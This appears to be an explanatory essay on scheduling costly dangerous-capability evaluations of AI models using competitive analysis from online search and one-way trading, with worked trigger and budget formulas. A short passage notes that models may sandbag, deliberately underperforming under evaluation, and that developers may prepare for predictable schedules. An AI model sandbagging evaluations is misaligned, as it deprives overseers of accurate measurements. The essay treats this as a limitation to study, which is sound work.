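# When to Run Costly AI Capability Evaluations: Online Search and One-Way Trading under an Unknown Trend

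## The problem: few full evaluations and no reliable trend

A capability evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do. Developers and government institutes run these tests mainly to learn whether a model could help someone cause serious harm, for example by guiding a beginner through making a known biological weapon, or by breaking into well-defended computer systems without human help. Some tests are automatic and quick, but the most important ones take weeks of work, a great deal of computing power and the time of human experts, so nobody can run them on every version of every model. Developers and regulators therefore have to decide when to run their few full tests, while models keep improving at a rate nobody can predict.

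Computer scientists have long studied a similar problem under the names *online search* and *one-way trading*. A trader holds dollars and wants yen. Each day, the trader sees one exchange rate and must decide whether to convert at that rate, without knowing future rates or being able to convert back. Researchers have developed rules for this decision and proved how much worse each rule can do than a trader who knew every rate in advance. The proofs hold for any sequence of rates within given upper and lower limits, and they don't require a forecast of where rates are heading.

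### Quick checks and full evaluations

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), the company's policy on capabilities that could lead to severe harm, separates two kinds of test. "Scalable evaluations" are automated, and each has a preset score indicating that a model may have reached a dangerous level. "Deep dives" gather further evidence through human experts who try to draw out harmful behaviour, laboratory studies, or assessments by outside organisations. Every covered model goes through the scalable evaluations before deployment, and an internal committee then decides whether to ask for a deep dive. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that a new version of the framework was on the way, after the company's Astra model had neared a critical threshold for cyber capability.

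*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which describes Google DeepMind's approach, lists a similar range of evaluations, from multiple-choice questions, through tasks that a model carries out as an agent, to human uplift trials, in which researchers measure how well people manage a difficult or dangerous task with the model's help.

From here on, a *full evaluation* means a complete assessment from the expensive end of that range, with strong *elicitation*, meaning the prompting, tools, fine-tuning and computing budget that bring out what a model can do. Shah and colleagues cite a case in which elicitation with tools and step-by-step reasoning improved performance on a cybersecurity benchmark by up to twenty times. OpenAI tests with the highest settings, the best available supporting software and a model variant that almost never refuses, and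 still treats any single result as a lower bound on what the model can do.

A *proxy* is a cheap signal that a tester sees before deciding whether to run a full evaluation, such as the result of a short benchmark or the amount of computation used in training. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) points out that developers usually know their training compute before development starts, whereas capability tests can only be run once there is a model to test. It recommends using compute as a first filter, followed by the more expensive and more informative capability tests. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) sketches a similar sequence for cyber risk. Its cheap test gives the model strong guidance, so a failure is informative but a success is only weak evidence of danger, and a regulator might ask for costlier tests once other indicators of risk appear.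 The JRC, the European Commission's research service, also recommends tiered testing, with the rigorous tests reserved for some models. These proposals help testers decide which model should get a full evaluation, but they offer less guidance on how to ration a few evaluations over a period when better models may or may not arrive.

### Why the runs are few and the trend unreliable

Time alone limits the number of full evaluations. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) reports that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. With three weeks or less, outside evaluators usually cannot design new methods, adapt old ones or repeat failed tests. A team that spent 20 business days on each evaluation, one after another, would finish at most 13 a year,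 ignoring holidays, and those would have to cover every model and every kind of risk. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) writes in *Optimal stopping* that evaluations are getting longer and more expensive while faster release cycles leave less time for them. Some now use hundreds of millions of tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes.

Shah and colleagues write that evaluations "can't be run constantly in practice", so they propose a safety buffer. The developer picks a pass mark meant to show that the model is still some distance short of the dangerous level, and measures that distance in months or in *effective compute*, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms and data. A buffer in months only works if somebody knows how much capability can change in that time. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one company's framework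 a score of 10% for evaluation frequency, partly because the company doesn't explain the size of its buffer or what determines how often it tests. The reviewers also object to waiting for a noticeable jump in capability before testing again, since the jump may already be too large for the safeguards.

A tester can rely on the trend only up to a point. Shah and colleagues assume that general capabilities will not leap far ahead while inputs such as compute and research effort grow gradually. They assume nothing about speed per calendar year, because AI systems that automate research could accelerate progress. A tester who shares both views can expect capabilities to pass through the intermediate levels but cannot predict when. Timing is also uncertain because, according to OpenAI, advances in reasoning can unlock new capabilities with less training than before, so better models arrive more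 often. If that is right, training compute has presumably become a worse proxy for capability.

### Deciding before the path is complete

A decision problem is *online* when the decision maker has to act while information is still arriving. Here, that information is the *capability path*, the sequence of capability levels that models reach over time. Someone with perfect hindsight could choose where to test after seeing the whole path, but an online rule can depend only on the path so far.

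The *competitive ratio* compares the two:

$$c = \max_{\text{all paths}} \frac{\text{best result possible in hindsight}}{\text{result of the rule}}$$

A ratio of 1 means that the rule always matches the best result possible in hindsight, and a ratio of 3 means that it always gets at least a third of that result. Authors in this field often attribute the worst path to an *adversary*, an imaginary opponent who knows the rule and picks the path on which it does worst.

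The running example uses a capability scale from m = 1 to M = 16, in illustrative units. The range ratio M/m, which the papers write as φ or θ, is 16, or four doublings. In this example, a full evaluation is worth the level of the model it tests, so evaluating a model at level 8 is worth 8. If the chance to test disappears before the tester runs a full evaluation, the tester gets only a hurried substitute worth 1. Both assumptions are crude. Ratios on the scale must also be meaningful. "Twice as capable" makes sense if the scale measures the length of task a model can complete, but not if it is an index with an arbitrary zero.

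Suppose that one evaluation remains and the level has just jumped to 8. The path either ends here without warning or goes on to 16. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

| Choice | Result if the path ends at 8 | Result if it reaches 16 | Worst ratio to hindsight | Worst shortfall from hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test now | 8 | 8 | 16/8 = 2 | 16 − 8 = 8 |
| Wait for 16 | 1 | 16 | 8/1 = 8 | 8 − 1 = 7 |

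Testing now has the better worst-case competitive ratio, 2 against 8 for waiting. *Regret* is the difference between the best result in hindsight and the result obtained, while the competitive ratio is their quotient. Waiting has the smaller worst-case regret, 7 against 8 for testing now. Comparing expected values also requires the probability q that the path continues. Waiting is worth 16q + (1 − q) on average, which exceeds the 8 from testing now when q is above 7/15, or about 47%.

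The three measures can disagree even in the simplest case, and none is correct in general. A tester with a trustworthy q should use it, but nobody has one, which is the reason to use a worst-case measure. The drawback is that the rule then prepares for paths that may be quite implausible. The choice between ratio and regret is less clear than the trading literature suggests. The ratio treats losing half the possible value as equally bad at every level, while regret gives more weight to paths that climb high. If a missed opportunity at level 16 matters far more than one at level 2, there is a good case for using regret. Still, most of the available guarantees are for the ratio, and *A Comparison of Performance Measures via Online Search* (2011) describes competitive analysis, which uses the ratio, as the most widely used way to judge online algorithms.

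### Three different aims

"When should we test?" can mean at least three things, and they need different mathematics.

One aim is to run a single test when it is most valuable, though the chance to test may end without warning, for instance if the developer releases the model or an outside evaluator loses access to it. This is online search in the strict sense. The value of evaluating the current model corresponds to the exchange rate, and using the evaluation on that model is the irrevocable action. The loss is the value of testing at the best moment on the path divided by the value at the moment chosen. A tester can go wrong by testing too early or by waiting for a value that never comes.

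A tester with a budget for several tests aims to spread it well. If the budget consists of k whole evaluations, the problem is *k-search*; if the tester can spend it in fractions, such as hours of expert time, it is one-way trading. The price is the same as before, each evaluation or fraction can be used only once, and the loss compares the best total in hindsight with the total obtained. *Threshold Policies with Tight Guarantees for Online Selection with Convex Costs* (2023) recounts that any one-way trading rule also works as a randomised rule for a single search. Converting a quarter of the money at some rate yields the same amount as converting all of it with probability one quarter yields on average. But comparing totals only makes sense if the values of the parts add up. They do in currency trading, where a second dollar buys as many yen as the first at the same rate, but a second full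 evaluation of a nearly identical model may teach the tester very little.

The remaining aim is to catch a threshold crossing soon after it happens. Suppose new safeguards become necessary at level 8 and only a full evaluation can show whether a model has reached it. The loss is the *overshoot*, the level at detection divided by the level at the crossing. A tester who evaluates at level 7 and next at level 14 detects the crossing with an overshoot of 14/8 = 1.75. The level at detection corresponds to the price in the trading problem, but here a higher level is worse. The irrevocable step is letting capability rise untested, because no later test can make the warning earlier. Saving evaluations for high levels can be sensible when each test is worth the level it measures, but it is the wrong strategy for this aim.

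Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, built a formal model of this last problem. They rank tests by the severity of the danger each can detect and write r(y) for the rate at which the tests pick up danger level y. The estimate of a model's danger is the highest level that any test demonstrates. If the true level is $y_t$, the chance that the estimate reaches a threshold $y^*$ below it is

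$$1 - \exp\left(-\int_{y^*}^{y_t} r(u)\,du\right)$$

In the running example, with a threshold of 8 and a constant detection rate of 0.5 per unit, a test detects a model at level 10 with probability 1 − 1/e, about 63%, and has no chance of detecting a model at exactly 8 (this calculation is not in Bova and colleagues' paper). Discovery can therefore be late because the test was run late or because it was weak, and a better schedule only fixes the first problem. Bova and colleagues attribute poor detection to uncertainty about how capabilities develop and to competition between developers. They advise testers to divide their investment between tests near the current frontier and tests for more severe dangers.

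### Two meanings of "adversarial"

The adversary in competitive analysis is a device for proofs, and nobody actually chooses the capability path to make the tester do badly. A guarantee that holds on the worst path also holds on every other path. When a rule makes random choices, authors usually assume an *oblivious* adversary, who knows the rule but not the outcomes of those choices. An *adaptive* adversary sees each outcome as it occurs.

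A developer that responds to the evaluation schedule poses a separate problem. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which considers evaluators working inside AI companies, compares ad hoc, periodic, event-based and unannounced timing. It warns that a predictable schedule may give a developer time to prepare by curating documents or influencing how staff behave. The model may also respond. OpenAI uses the word *sandbagging* for a model's ability and tendency to perform differently under evaluation than in real conditions.

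Worst-case guarantees hold for every path the levels might take, but they assume that a tester who acts at level 8 gets what level 8 is worth. They do not cover a developer who tidies up before the tester's visit or a model that underperforms on purpose, because both spoil the measurement without changing the path.

### A theory built for trading

This theory comes from another field, and using it to schedule evaluations appears to be new. Searches up to October 2026 found no published work that applies online search or one-way trading to the timing of capability evaluations. The closest work includes AISI's tool optstop, which applies optimal stopping within a single evaluation. It keeps repeating tasks whose results are still uncertain and stops when the estimate is precise enough or has settled. In nine test settings on public benchmarks, it saved between 57% and 97% of the planned runs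 without affecting the scores, though AISI concedes that the savings would be smaller if fewer runs had been planned in the first place. The underlying paper, Pilditch's *Knowing When to Stop*, treats evaluation as sequential measurement. This approach can make each full evaluation cheaper, but it doesn't address when to begin the next one. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) also rations a fixed budget for deep testing, but it allocates that budget across the prompts most likely to hide a failure, not across calendar time.

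Search theory has been applied outside finance before. *Cost Minimizing Online Algorithms for Energy Storage Management with Worst-case Guarantee* (2015) starts from the problem of buying at the lowest price and lists how a battery differs: demand recurs, capacity is finite, charging has losses and speed limits, and renewable supply is intermittent. Small changes to the problem can matter a great deal. For example, random choices can improve the achievable ratio from the square root of the range ratio to the order of its logarithm for a seller looking for the highest price, but they bring no such improvement for a buyer looking for the lowest price.

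Evaluation differs from currency trading in three ways. A trader sees the exchange rate for free, while a tester sees only a proxy until someone has paid for the full evaluation. Announcing a test date can change what a developer does, whereas one small trader does not move the market. Finally, a trader cannot reverse a purchase of yen, but an evaluator who has kept a copy of last month's model can still test it. The standard search problem rules out this option, which is called *recall*.

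## Timing a single evaluation with a trigger level

Ran El-Yaniv, Amos Fiat, Richard Karp and G. Turpin gave online search its standard form in *Optimal Search and One-Way Trading Online Algorithms* (2001). In their version, the trader knows in advance only that all prices lie between a minimum m and a maximum M.

The simplest rule fixes a number p beforehand and accepts the first price that is at least p. Papers on search call p the reservation price. For a tester, p is a *trigger level*, and the only decision is how high to set it. The calculations on the capability scale below apply or extend published formulas but do not appear in the papers themselves.

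### Balancing two mistakes

A tester who follows a trigger p can act too early or never act. In the first case, the tester evaluates when the level reaches p, and the path then climbs to M. The best value in hindsight was M and the tester got p, so the ratio is M/p. In the second case, the path peaks just below p and the chance to test disappears. The tester is left with m when almost p was available, so the ratio is almost p/m.

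Raising the trigger makes the first mistake cheaper and the second more expensive. The worse of the two is therefore smallest when they are equal:

$$\frac{M}{p} = \frac{p}{m} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = \sqrt{Mm}, \qquad \text{competitive ratio} = \sqrt{M/m}$$

In the running example, with m = 1 and M = 16, the trigger is 4 and the ratio is also 4. A trigger of 2 could give a ratio of 8 if the path climbs to 16, and a trigger of 8 could give a ratio of nearly 8 if the path peaks just below 8.

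No deterministic rule can improve on this. Suppose the path opens at level 4. If the tester evaluates, the path then rises to 16. If the tester waits, the chance to test disappears, leaving only the fallback, worth 1. Both choices lose a factor of 4, and a deterministic rule must choose one of them. *Advice Complexity of the Online Search Problem* (Clemente, Hromkovič and colleagues, 2016) likewise gives √(M/m) as the best ratio that a deterministic rule can achieve without outside information.

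A sudden jump past the trigger reduces the worst-case loss, because the full loss M/p occurs only when the level lands exactly on the trigger. If capability jumps from 3 to 8, the tester evaluates at 8 and can lose at most a factor of 2.

Waiting for confirmation is much more dangerous. *A Comparison of Performance Measures via Online Search* includes a rule that accepts the second price at or above p instead of the first, and its competitive ratio is M/m, the worst possible. A cautious tester might want two high readings before running an expensive evaluation, but if the first reading is 16 and access ends before the second, the tester gets 1.

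### Drawing the trigger at random

El-Yaniv and colleagues also proposed a randomised rule called EXPO. The tester draws one of the triggers m, 2m, 4m and so on up to M/2, each with equal probability, and then sticks to it. On the running scale the candidates are 1, 2, 4 and 8. If the path climbs gradually to 16, it meets whichever trigger the tester drew, so the average result and the ratio are

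$$\frac{1+2+4+8}{4} = 3.75, \qquad \frac{16}{3.75} \approx 4.27$$

Lower peaks give slightly lower ratios. On a path that stops just below 8, the first three triggers yield 1, 2 and 4, and the last yields the fallback of 1, for an average of 2 and a ratio of 4. The worst-case ratio is thus about 4.27, so EXPO does a little worse than the fixed trigger.

EXPO does far better than the fixed trigger on wider ranges. With k doublings between m and M, EXPO's ratio stays close to k, while the fixed trigger's ratio is $2^{k/2}$. At M/m = 1,024, EXPO's ratio is about 10 and the fixed trigger's is 32.

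EXPO isn't the best random rule, either. On the running scale, a quarter of its draws fall on trigger 1, which never earns more than the fallback. Christianson, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-Sensitive Online Algorithms*, give the best achievable ratio as

$$c = 1 + W_0\!\left(\frac{M/m - 1}{e}\right)$$

where $W_0(x)$ is the number w that solves $we^w = x$. At M/m = 16 this comes to 2.38. The best rule never draws a trigger below 2.38, because a path that peaks lower than that costs at most a factor of 2.38 even if no test takes place.

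| Range ratio M/m | Fixed trigger | EXPO | Best random rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 | 4.27 | 2.38 |
| 64 | 8 | 6.10 | 3.31 |
| 1,024 | 32 | 10.01 | 5.44 |

All the figures for random rules are averages over the random draw, but a tester with one evaluation draws only once. Christianson and colleagues note that randomised algorithms in general improve the average result over many problems, while any single run can turn out very differently. They therefore judge a rule by its average result over a chosen share of its worst outcomes. Randomisation stops helping once that share is half or less, and the fixed trigger √(Mm) is then optimal again.

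For EXPO at M/m = 1,024, on a path that climbs all the way to M, the worst half of the draws are the triggers 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. They average 6.2, which gives a ratio of about 165, while the fixed trigger guarantees a ratio of at most 32. Randomising might suit an institute that times evaluations for dozens of unrelated models and cares about the total. For the last evaluation of one model family, where a bad draw could mean missing something serious, the fixed trigger looks better.

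### What the rule needs to know

The formula √(Mm) depends on both ends of the range. A tester may have a fair idea of m, which is roughly the level of today's models, but must guess M, the level of the most capable model that will appear before the chance to test runs out. If the estimate of M is wrong by a factor of x in either direction, the guaranteed ratio worsens by a factor of only √x. For example, suppose m is 1 and a tester plans for an M of 16 when the true value is 256. The tester sets the trigger at 4 and risks a ratio of 64, whereas the correct trigger of 16 would have guaranteed a ratio of 16.

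Not knowing where the range begins is worse. Suppose the tester knows that the highest possible level is sixteen times the lowest, but knows neither value. A first reading of 8 could be the bottom of a range from 8 to 128 or the top of a range from 0.5 to 8. In the worst case, the level rises to 128 if the tester evaluates now, and the opportunity closes with a fallback worth 0.5 if the tester waits. Either way, the best level is 16 times what the tester gets, so no deterministic rule can guarantee a better ratio than M/m, which the tester can achieve by accepting any level at all.

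In *Competitive Algorithms for Unbounded One-Way Trading*, Chin, Fu and colleagues (2015) drop the bounds. Their seller doesn't know m, M or their ratio, treats the first price as the lowest, and sells a little more of the stock at each new high. A tester can use the same method to draw a single trigger at random, by treating the fraction of stock sold at each price as the probability of choosing that level.

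The tester draws the trigger at random from a decreasing probability density f(x), with triggers and results measured in multiples of the first level. If the path peaks at r, the average result is at least $f(r)\,r^2/2$, so the ratio is at most $2/(r f(r))$. A larger f lowers this bound, but the total area under f must be 1. The function 1/x falls too slowly, because the area under it is infinite. The function $1/x^{1+\varepsilon}$ has a finite area, but it falls so fast that the ratio would grow like a power of r. Chin and colleagues choose functions in between, such as $1/(x(\ln x)^{1+\varepsilon})$, and get ratios that grow only slightly faster than the logarithm of r. They also prove that no rule can do much better. For goods sold in whole units, they show that without the random draw, no rule can guarantee a ratio noticeably below r.

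The ratio can still be large even though it grows slowly. A simple version of their method, with ε = 1, gives a ratio of about 6 on a path that climbs sixteenfold and about 57 on one that climbs 1,024-fold. A tester who knew the range could guarantee ratios of 2.38 and 5.44 with the best random rule, or 4 and 32 with a fixed trigger. So even a rough upper bound is worth having on the ranges a tester is likely to plan for.

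A small amount of reliable information about the path helps even more. Clemente and colleagues imagine an adviser who has seen the whole path and may pass on b bits, that is, b answers to yes-or-no questions. The best possible ratio is then

$$\left(\frac{M}{m}\right)^{1/(2^b+1)}$$

With one bit of advice, the running example needs two triggers, 2.52 and 6.35, which divide the scale into three steps of equal proportion. The adviser says whether the peak will reach the upper trigger. If it will, the tester uses 6.35 and loses at most a factor of 16/6.35 = 2.52. If it won't, the tester uses 2.52, and the loss is again at most a factor of 2.52. The advice improves the guarantee from 4 to 2.52 on every run, not just on average. But the adviser must never be wrong, and no real forecaster of AI progress meets that standard.

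### When waiting is simply right

Published versions of the problem differ in what happens to a player who has accepted no price by the end. In the versions used by Clemente and colleagues and *A Comparison of Performance Measures*, the player must take the last price, whatever it is. In Christianson and colleagues' version, the player gets the lowest possible price, m. This difference hardly matters for currency, because exchange rates can fall and the last price may itself be m, but it matters a great deal for capability.

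If capability only ever rises, however, the last model is also the best one to test. If the tester learns that the end has come while there is still time to run the evaluation, the right policy is to wait until then and test the current model. This policy has a ratio of 1 at any rate of progress, while a tester who used the trigger of 4 could lose a factor of 4.

Even a warning too short for a complete evaluation can be useful if it leaves time for a shortened test worth some fraction λ of the full value. Waiting for the warning then loses at most a factor of 1/λ on a rising path. The fixed trigger guarantees a factor of √(M/m), so waiting is at least as good once λ reaches √(m/M), which is one quarter in the running example. An agreement between a developer and an outside evaluator could solve much of the timing problem by requiring notice before access ends. The 20 business days in the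 European code of practice would usually be enough for the full test.

The theory becomes useful when such notice is missing. An institute might test unreleased models under a voluntary agreement that the company ends overnight, with its models at level 8 and the evaluation unused. A spending freeze might take back an agency's funds for a human uplift trial. A developer might publish a model's weights, the numbers that define it, earlier than planned. Anyone could still test that model, but the result could no longer keep people from downloading it. These cases are invented, but none requires unusually bad luck.

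The value of a test can also fall while access, money and time all remain. If a company replaces its flagship at level 8 with a cheaper model at level 3 and withdraws the old one, a tester who waited can evaluate only the weaker system. An evaluation meant to inform a release decision also loses much of its value once the company has decided. In such cases the value goes up and down like an exchange rate, even if the underlying technology never gets worse, so an announced end no longer makes waiting safe.

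### Is the trigger too cautious?

Competitive analysis is often criticised for judging rules by unlikely worst cases. Christianson and colleagues describe the usual adversarial setting as pessimistic and unrealistic. According to *A Comparison of Performance Measures*, researchers realised from the beginning that comparing a rule with perfect hindsight is unfair and can fail to distinguish between rules that perform quite differently in practice.

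El-Yaniv and colleagues answered this, as Clemente and colleagues recount. The usual alternative is to compute the trigger from an assumed probability distribution over prices, but the trader often doesn't know that distribution, and a worst-case guarantee doesn't require it. Clemente and colleagues add that some investors care about limiting losses as well as making gains. The reply is somewhat persuasive for capability testing, because testers lack forecasts of the path.

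A trigger of 4 does worst on two paths, and one of them is a gradual climb from 1 to 16, which many people would call the normal course of AI progress. A tester who thinks a steady climb is much more likely than a sudden loss of access has good reason to set the trigger higher, even if they can't say how much more likely it is.

How much higher depends on what the tester wants to protect against. *A Comparison of Performance Measures* analyzes the same family of triggers with seven methods. The methods that identify a best trigger give three different values, which are 4, 8.5 and 16 on the running scale.

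| Trigger | Worst ratio to hindsight | Worst shortfall from hindsight | Method that prefers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| √(mM) = 4 | 4 | 12 | Competitive analysis |
| (m + M)/2 = 8.5 | 8.5 | 7.5 | Relative interval analysis |
| M = 16 | 16 | 15 | Average analysis |

Relative interval analysis compares two rules by the difference between their results. By this measure, the best trigger is halfway between m and M, because the worst loss from acting too early then equals the worst loss from waiting too long. A tester who acts at 8.5 before a climb to 16 loses 7.5, and a tester who holds out for 8.5 on a path that peaks just below it loses the same amount. This trigger suits a tester who prefers to minimise regret, and it is more than twice as high as the competitive one.

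Average analysis gives equal weight to every possible sequence of whole-number prices and considers long sequences. Any price will turn up in a long enough random sequence, so the best policy is to wait for the maximum. With sixteen equally likely levels, a trigger of 16 does better than a trigger of 15 only if the sequence has at least 43 entries. This recommendation is of little use to a tester, because a developer doesn't release 43 frontier models before the chance to test runs out, and successive models are far from independent draws.

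The remaining methods help less. Random-order analysis, which averages over all orderings of the same prices, also favours √(mM). A method that compares rules on their worst orderings gives √(mM) some support but doesn't strictly rank the rules. Under two others, the triggers are either mostly incomparable or all equally good. *A Comparison of Performance Measures* interprets the three answers as different degrees of risk aversion. For a single evaluation, the practical choice is between triggers of 4 and 8.5. It depends on whether missing a model at level 16 is much worse than missing one at level 4 or only proportionally worse.

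## Dividing a budget among several evaluations

A tester with only one evaluation has to commit to one trigger, and every trigger does badly on some path. Splitting the budget across several evaluations lets the tester hedge, spending part of it early in case access ends and keeping the rest in case the level climbs. El-Yaniv and colleagues worked out how to do this for currency exchange, in a problem called one-way trading, and their solution is the *threat-based policy*. The figures for the running example are again new calculations.

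Suppose for now that the tester has a budget of 1,000 hours of expert time and can divide it as finely as they like. As before, an hour spent testing a model is worth that model's level, and any hour left over when access ends is worth the fallback of 1.

### Spending just enough

The tester picks a target ratio r and then follows two rules:

1. Spend only when the level reaches a new high.
2. At a new high, spend just enough to keep the ratio at r even if the level then falls to m for good.

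The "threat" in the policy's name is the fall to m. When the level is below an earlier peak, the best result in hindsight hasn't improved, so the tester has no reason to spend more.

The rules lead to an exact formula. Let s be the fraction of the budget spent so far, V the value obtained from it, and p the highest level so far. If the level fell to m for good, the tester would end up with V plus the fallback on the unspent part. With hindsight, the tester would have spent everything at p. The second rule therefore requires

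$$V + (1-s)\,m = \frac{p}{r}$$

Before any spending, the left side is m, which is enough as long as p is below rm. Above that level, a small rise dp calls for a small amount of spending ds. This adds p ds to the value and removes m ds from the fallback, so

$$(p-m)\,ds = \frac{dp}{r} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad s(p) = \frac{1}{r}\,\ln\frac{p-m}{(r-1)\,m}$$

A more ambitious target means more spending at every level. The best target is the lowest r for which the budget lasts all the way to M. Setting s(M) = 1 gives

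$$(r-1)\,e^{r} = \frac{M}{m} - 1$$

With M/m = 16, r is about 2.38. On a gradual climb, the tester uses none of the budget below level 2.38, about 32% of it by level 4, 68% by level 8, and all of it by level 16. If the path ends at 8, the hours used produce 3.04 and the fallback adds 0.32, for a total of 3.36, which is 8 divided by 2.38.

A tester who aimed for a ratio of 2.2 would run out of budget at about level 11.8. If the path then climbed to 16, the actual ratio would be almost 3.

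A sudden jump gives the tester some choice in how much to spend. If the level goes straight from 1 to 8, the second rule requires only 34% of the budget, because every hour goes to a model at level 8. The guarantee also holds if the tester spends the 68% that the formula gives for a gradual climb. If the path ends at 8, spending 68% yields 5.8 and spending 34% yields 3.4. If the level then jumps to 16 and the tester spends the rest there, the total is 10.6 after spending 68% at level 8 and 13.3 after spending 34%. The guarantee doesn't determine which amount is better, so the tester can choose using a rough hunch about the path without risking much.

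### The worst path looks like a regular schedule

The equation for r assumes that the tester doesn't know how many models will appear. Suppose instead that the tester knows the path will reach at most n new highs. Write $p_i$ for the i-th of these, and set $p_0 = rm$. The second rule then requires the tester to spend

$$s_i = \frac{1}{r}\left(1 - \frac{p_{i-1}-m}{p_i-m}\right)$$

at the i-th new high. The hardest path for the policy is the one that uses up the most budget, which means the one with the smallest sum of the fractions $(p_{i-1}-m)/(p_i-m)$. On any path that ends at M, these fractions multiply to the same number, (r − 1)m/(M − m). Positive numbers with a fixed product have the smallest sum when they are all equal. On the worst path, the height above m therefore grows by the same factor each time, and the policy spends the same amount each time. The budget just lasts when

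$$r = n\left[1 - \left(\frac{(r-1)\,m}{M-m}\right)^{1/n}\right]$$

In the running example, knowing that at most four models will set new highs improves the guarantee r from 2.38 to 1.98. On the worst path, the levels are 2.94, 4.83, 8.58 and 16, and the tester spends a quarter of the budget at each.

If capability keeps climbing at that steady rate, the threat-based policy spends the same amount in each period, which investors call dollar-cost averaging. This gives some support to testing by the calendar. But when progress stalls, a calendar schedule still spends money testing models that are no better than the last one, while the threat-based policy spends nothing until capability reaches a new high.

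### Splitting the budget or drawing lots

A tester who can't divide an evaluation can choose a trigger at random, using s(p) as the probability that it is at or below p, and get the same result on average. Conversely, the probabilities of any random trigger can serve as shares of a budget. *Threshold Policies with Tight Guarantees for Online Selection with Convex Costs* therefore calls one-way trading and the search for a single highest price essentially equivalent, and 2.38 is the best average ratio for both.

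The equivalence holds only for averages. On a path that stops just below 8, a tester who divides the budget gets 3.36 for certain, while a tester who draws a trigger has a 32% chance of getting only the fallback, worth 1.

One measure of this risk is *value-at-risk*. *A Primal-Dual Approach to Randomized Online Bidding with Tail Constraints* (2026) defines it as the smallest loss that the tester exceeds with at most a chosen probability. A tester who accepts at most a 10% chance of getting only the fallback would reject the random trigger on this path.

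Dividing the budget also does better than drawing a trigger at random on the measure that Christianson and colleagues use, the average over the worst draws. For the worst half of draws, the hardest path peaks at about 5.56, the median trigger. None of those draws leads to a test, so the ratio is about 5.56, compared with 4 for the fixed trigger. Dividing the budget gives a ratio of at most 2.38 every time. If an evaluation can be divided without losing its value, there is no reason to draw the trigger at random.

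### A fixed number of whole evaluations

Most full evaluations are done as whole runs. *Online Search with Predictions* (Lee, Sun and colleagues, 2024) studies a seller with k units of energy. It starts from the known optimal rule for k-search, which sets k trigger prices in advance. The seller sells the first unit when the price reaches the lowest trigger, the next unit at the next trigger, and so on. The triggers rise because the early sales already protect against a price collapse, so the seller can wait for higher prices for the remaining units.

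Call the triggers $\Phi_1$ to $\Phi_k$, and let $\Phi_{k+1} = M$. The worst place for a path to peak is just below a trigger. If it peaks just below $\Phi_i$, the best result in hindsight is almost $k\Phi_i$, from k evaluations at the peak. The tester has run i − 1 evaluations at the lower triggers and gets the fallback for the rest. The best triggers make all these worst cases equally bad:

$$\frac{k\,\Phi_i}{\Phi_1 + \dots + \Phi_{i-1} + (k-i+1)\,m} = r \qquad \text{for } i = 1, \dots, k+1$$

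For i = 1, this gives $\Phi_1 = rm$. Multiplying out two neighbouring equations and subtracting one from the other gives

$$\Phi_{i+1} - m = (\Phi_i - m)\left(1 + \frac{r}{k}\right)$$

The height above m therefore grows by the same factor from one trigger to the next, and

$$\Phi_i = m\left[1 + (r-1)\left(1+\frac{r}{k}\right)^{i-1}\right], \qquad (r-1)\left(1+\frac{r}{k}\right)^{k} = \frac{M}{m} - 1$$

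With k = 1, the equation becomes r² = M/m, which is the square-root rule for a single evaluation. As k grows, $(1+r/k)^k$ approaches $e^r$ and the equation becomes the one for a freely divisible budget.

| Evaluations k | Triggers when M/m = 16 | Ratio when M/m = 16 | Ratio when M/m = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 32 |
| 2 | 3.21, 6.76 | 3.21 | 15.1 |
| 3 | 2.94, 4.83, 8.58 | 2.94 | 11.0 |
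| 4 | 2.80, 4.06, 6.19, 9.83 | 2.80 | 9.3 |
| 10 | from 2.55 upwards | 2.55 | 6.8 |
| Freely divisible budget | spending starts at 2.38 | 2.38 | 5.44 |

To check the row for three evaluations, suppose the path climbs to 16. The tester gets 2.94 + 4.83 + 8.58 = 16.35, while the best total in hindsight is 48, so the ratio is 2.94. If the path instead peaks just below 4.83, the tester runs only one evaluation and gets the fallback for the other two, for a total of 2.94 + 1 + 1 = 4.94. The best total in hindsight is then 14.5, so the ratio is again 2.94.

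The second evaluation improves the ratio by 0.79, the third by 0.27 and the fourth by 0.14. Three evaluations give about two-thirds of the improvement that a freely divisible budget would give. Extra runs matter much more on the wider range, because a single trigger is a poor hedge there. A tester who has little idea how far capability might climb therefore has more reason to pay for a second and third run.

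However, the ratio doesn't show whether a fourth run is worth its price, because it compares k evaluations with the best use of the same k evaluations. The total value keeps growing as runs are added. On a climb to 16, the totals for one to four runs are 4, 10.0, 16.3 and 22.9, so the fourth run adds more than the third did. These totals probably overstate the benefit of extra runs, because they count every run at its full value.

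### If the unspent budget is lost

So far, each unused evaluation has had a fallback value of 1, so a tester loses little by waiting at low levels. But a tester might have no fallback. For example, an agency may have to return unspent money, or a hurried test may yield no information.

Lin, Yi and colleagues (2019), in *Competitive Online Optimization under Inventory Constraints*, study a seller who may end up with unsold stock and gets nothing for it. Their approach, which they call CR-Pursuit, resembles the threat-based policy. In each round, the seller works out the best result possible in hindsight on the path so far and sells enough to stay within the target ratio. The best possible ratio for ordinary one-way trading is then

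$$r = 1 + \ln\frac{M}{m}$$

or 3.77 in the running example. Without a fallback, the required value p/r must come entirely from spending, so the tester has to spend a fraction 1/r straight away at level m. By level p, a tester on a gradual climb has spent a fraction (1 + ln(p/m))/r.

| Highest level so far | Spent, with a fallback of 1 | Spent, with no fallback |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 27% |
| 2 | 0% | 45% |
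| 4 | 32% | 63% |
| 8 | 68% | 82% |
| 16 | 100% | 100% |

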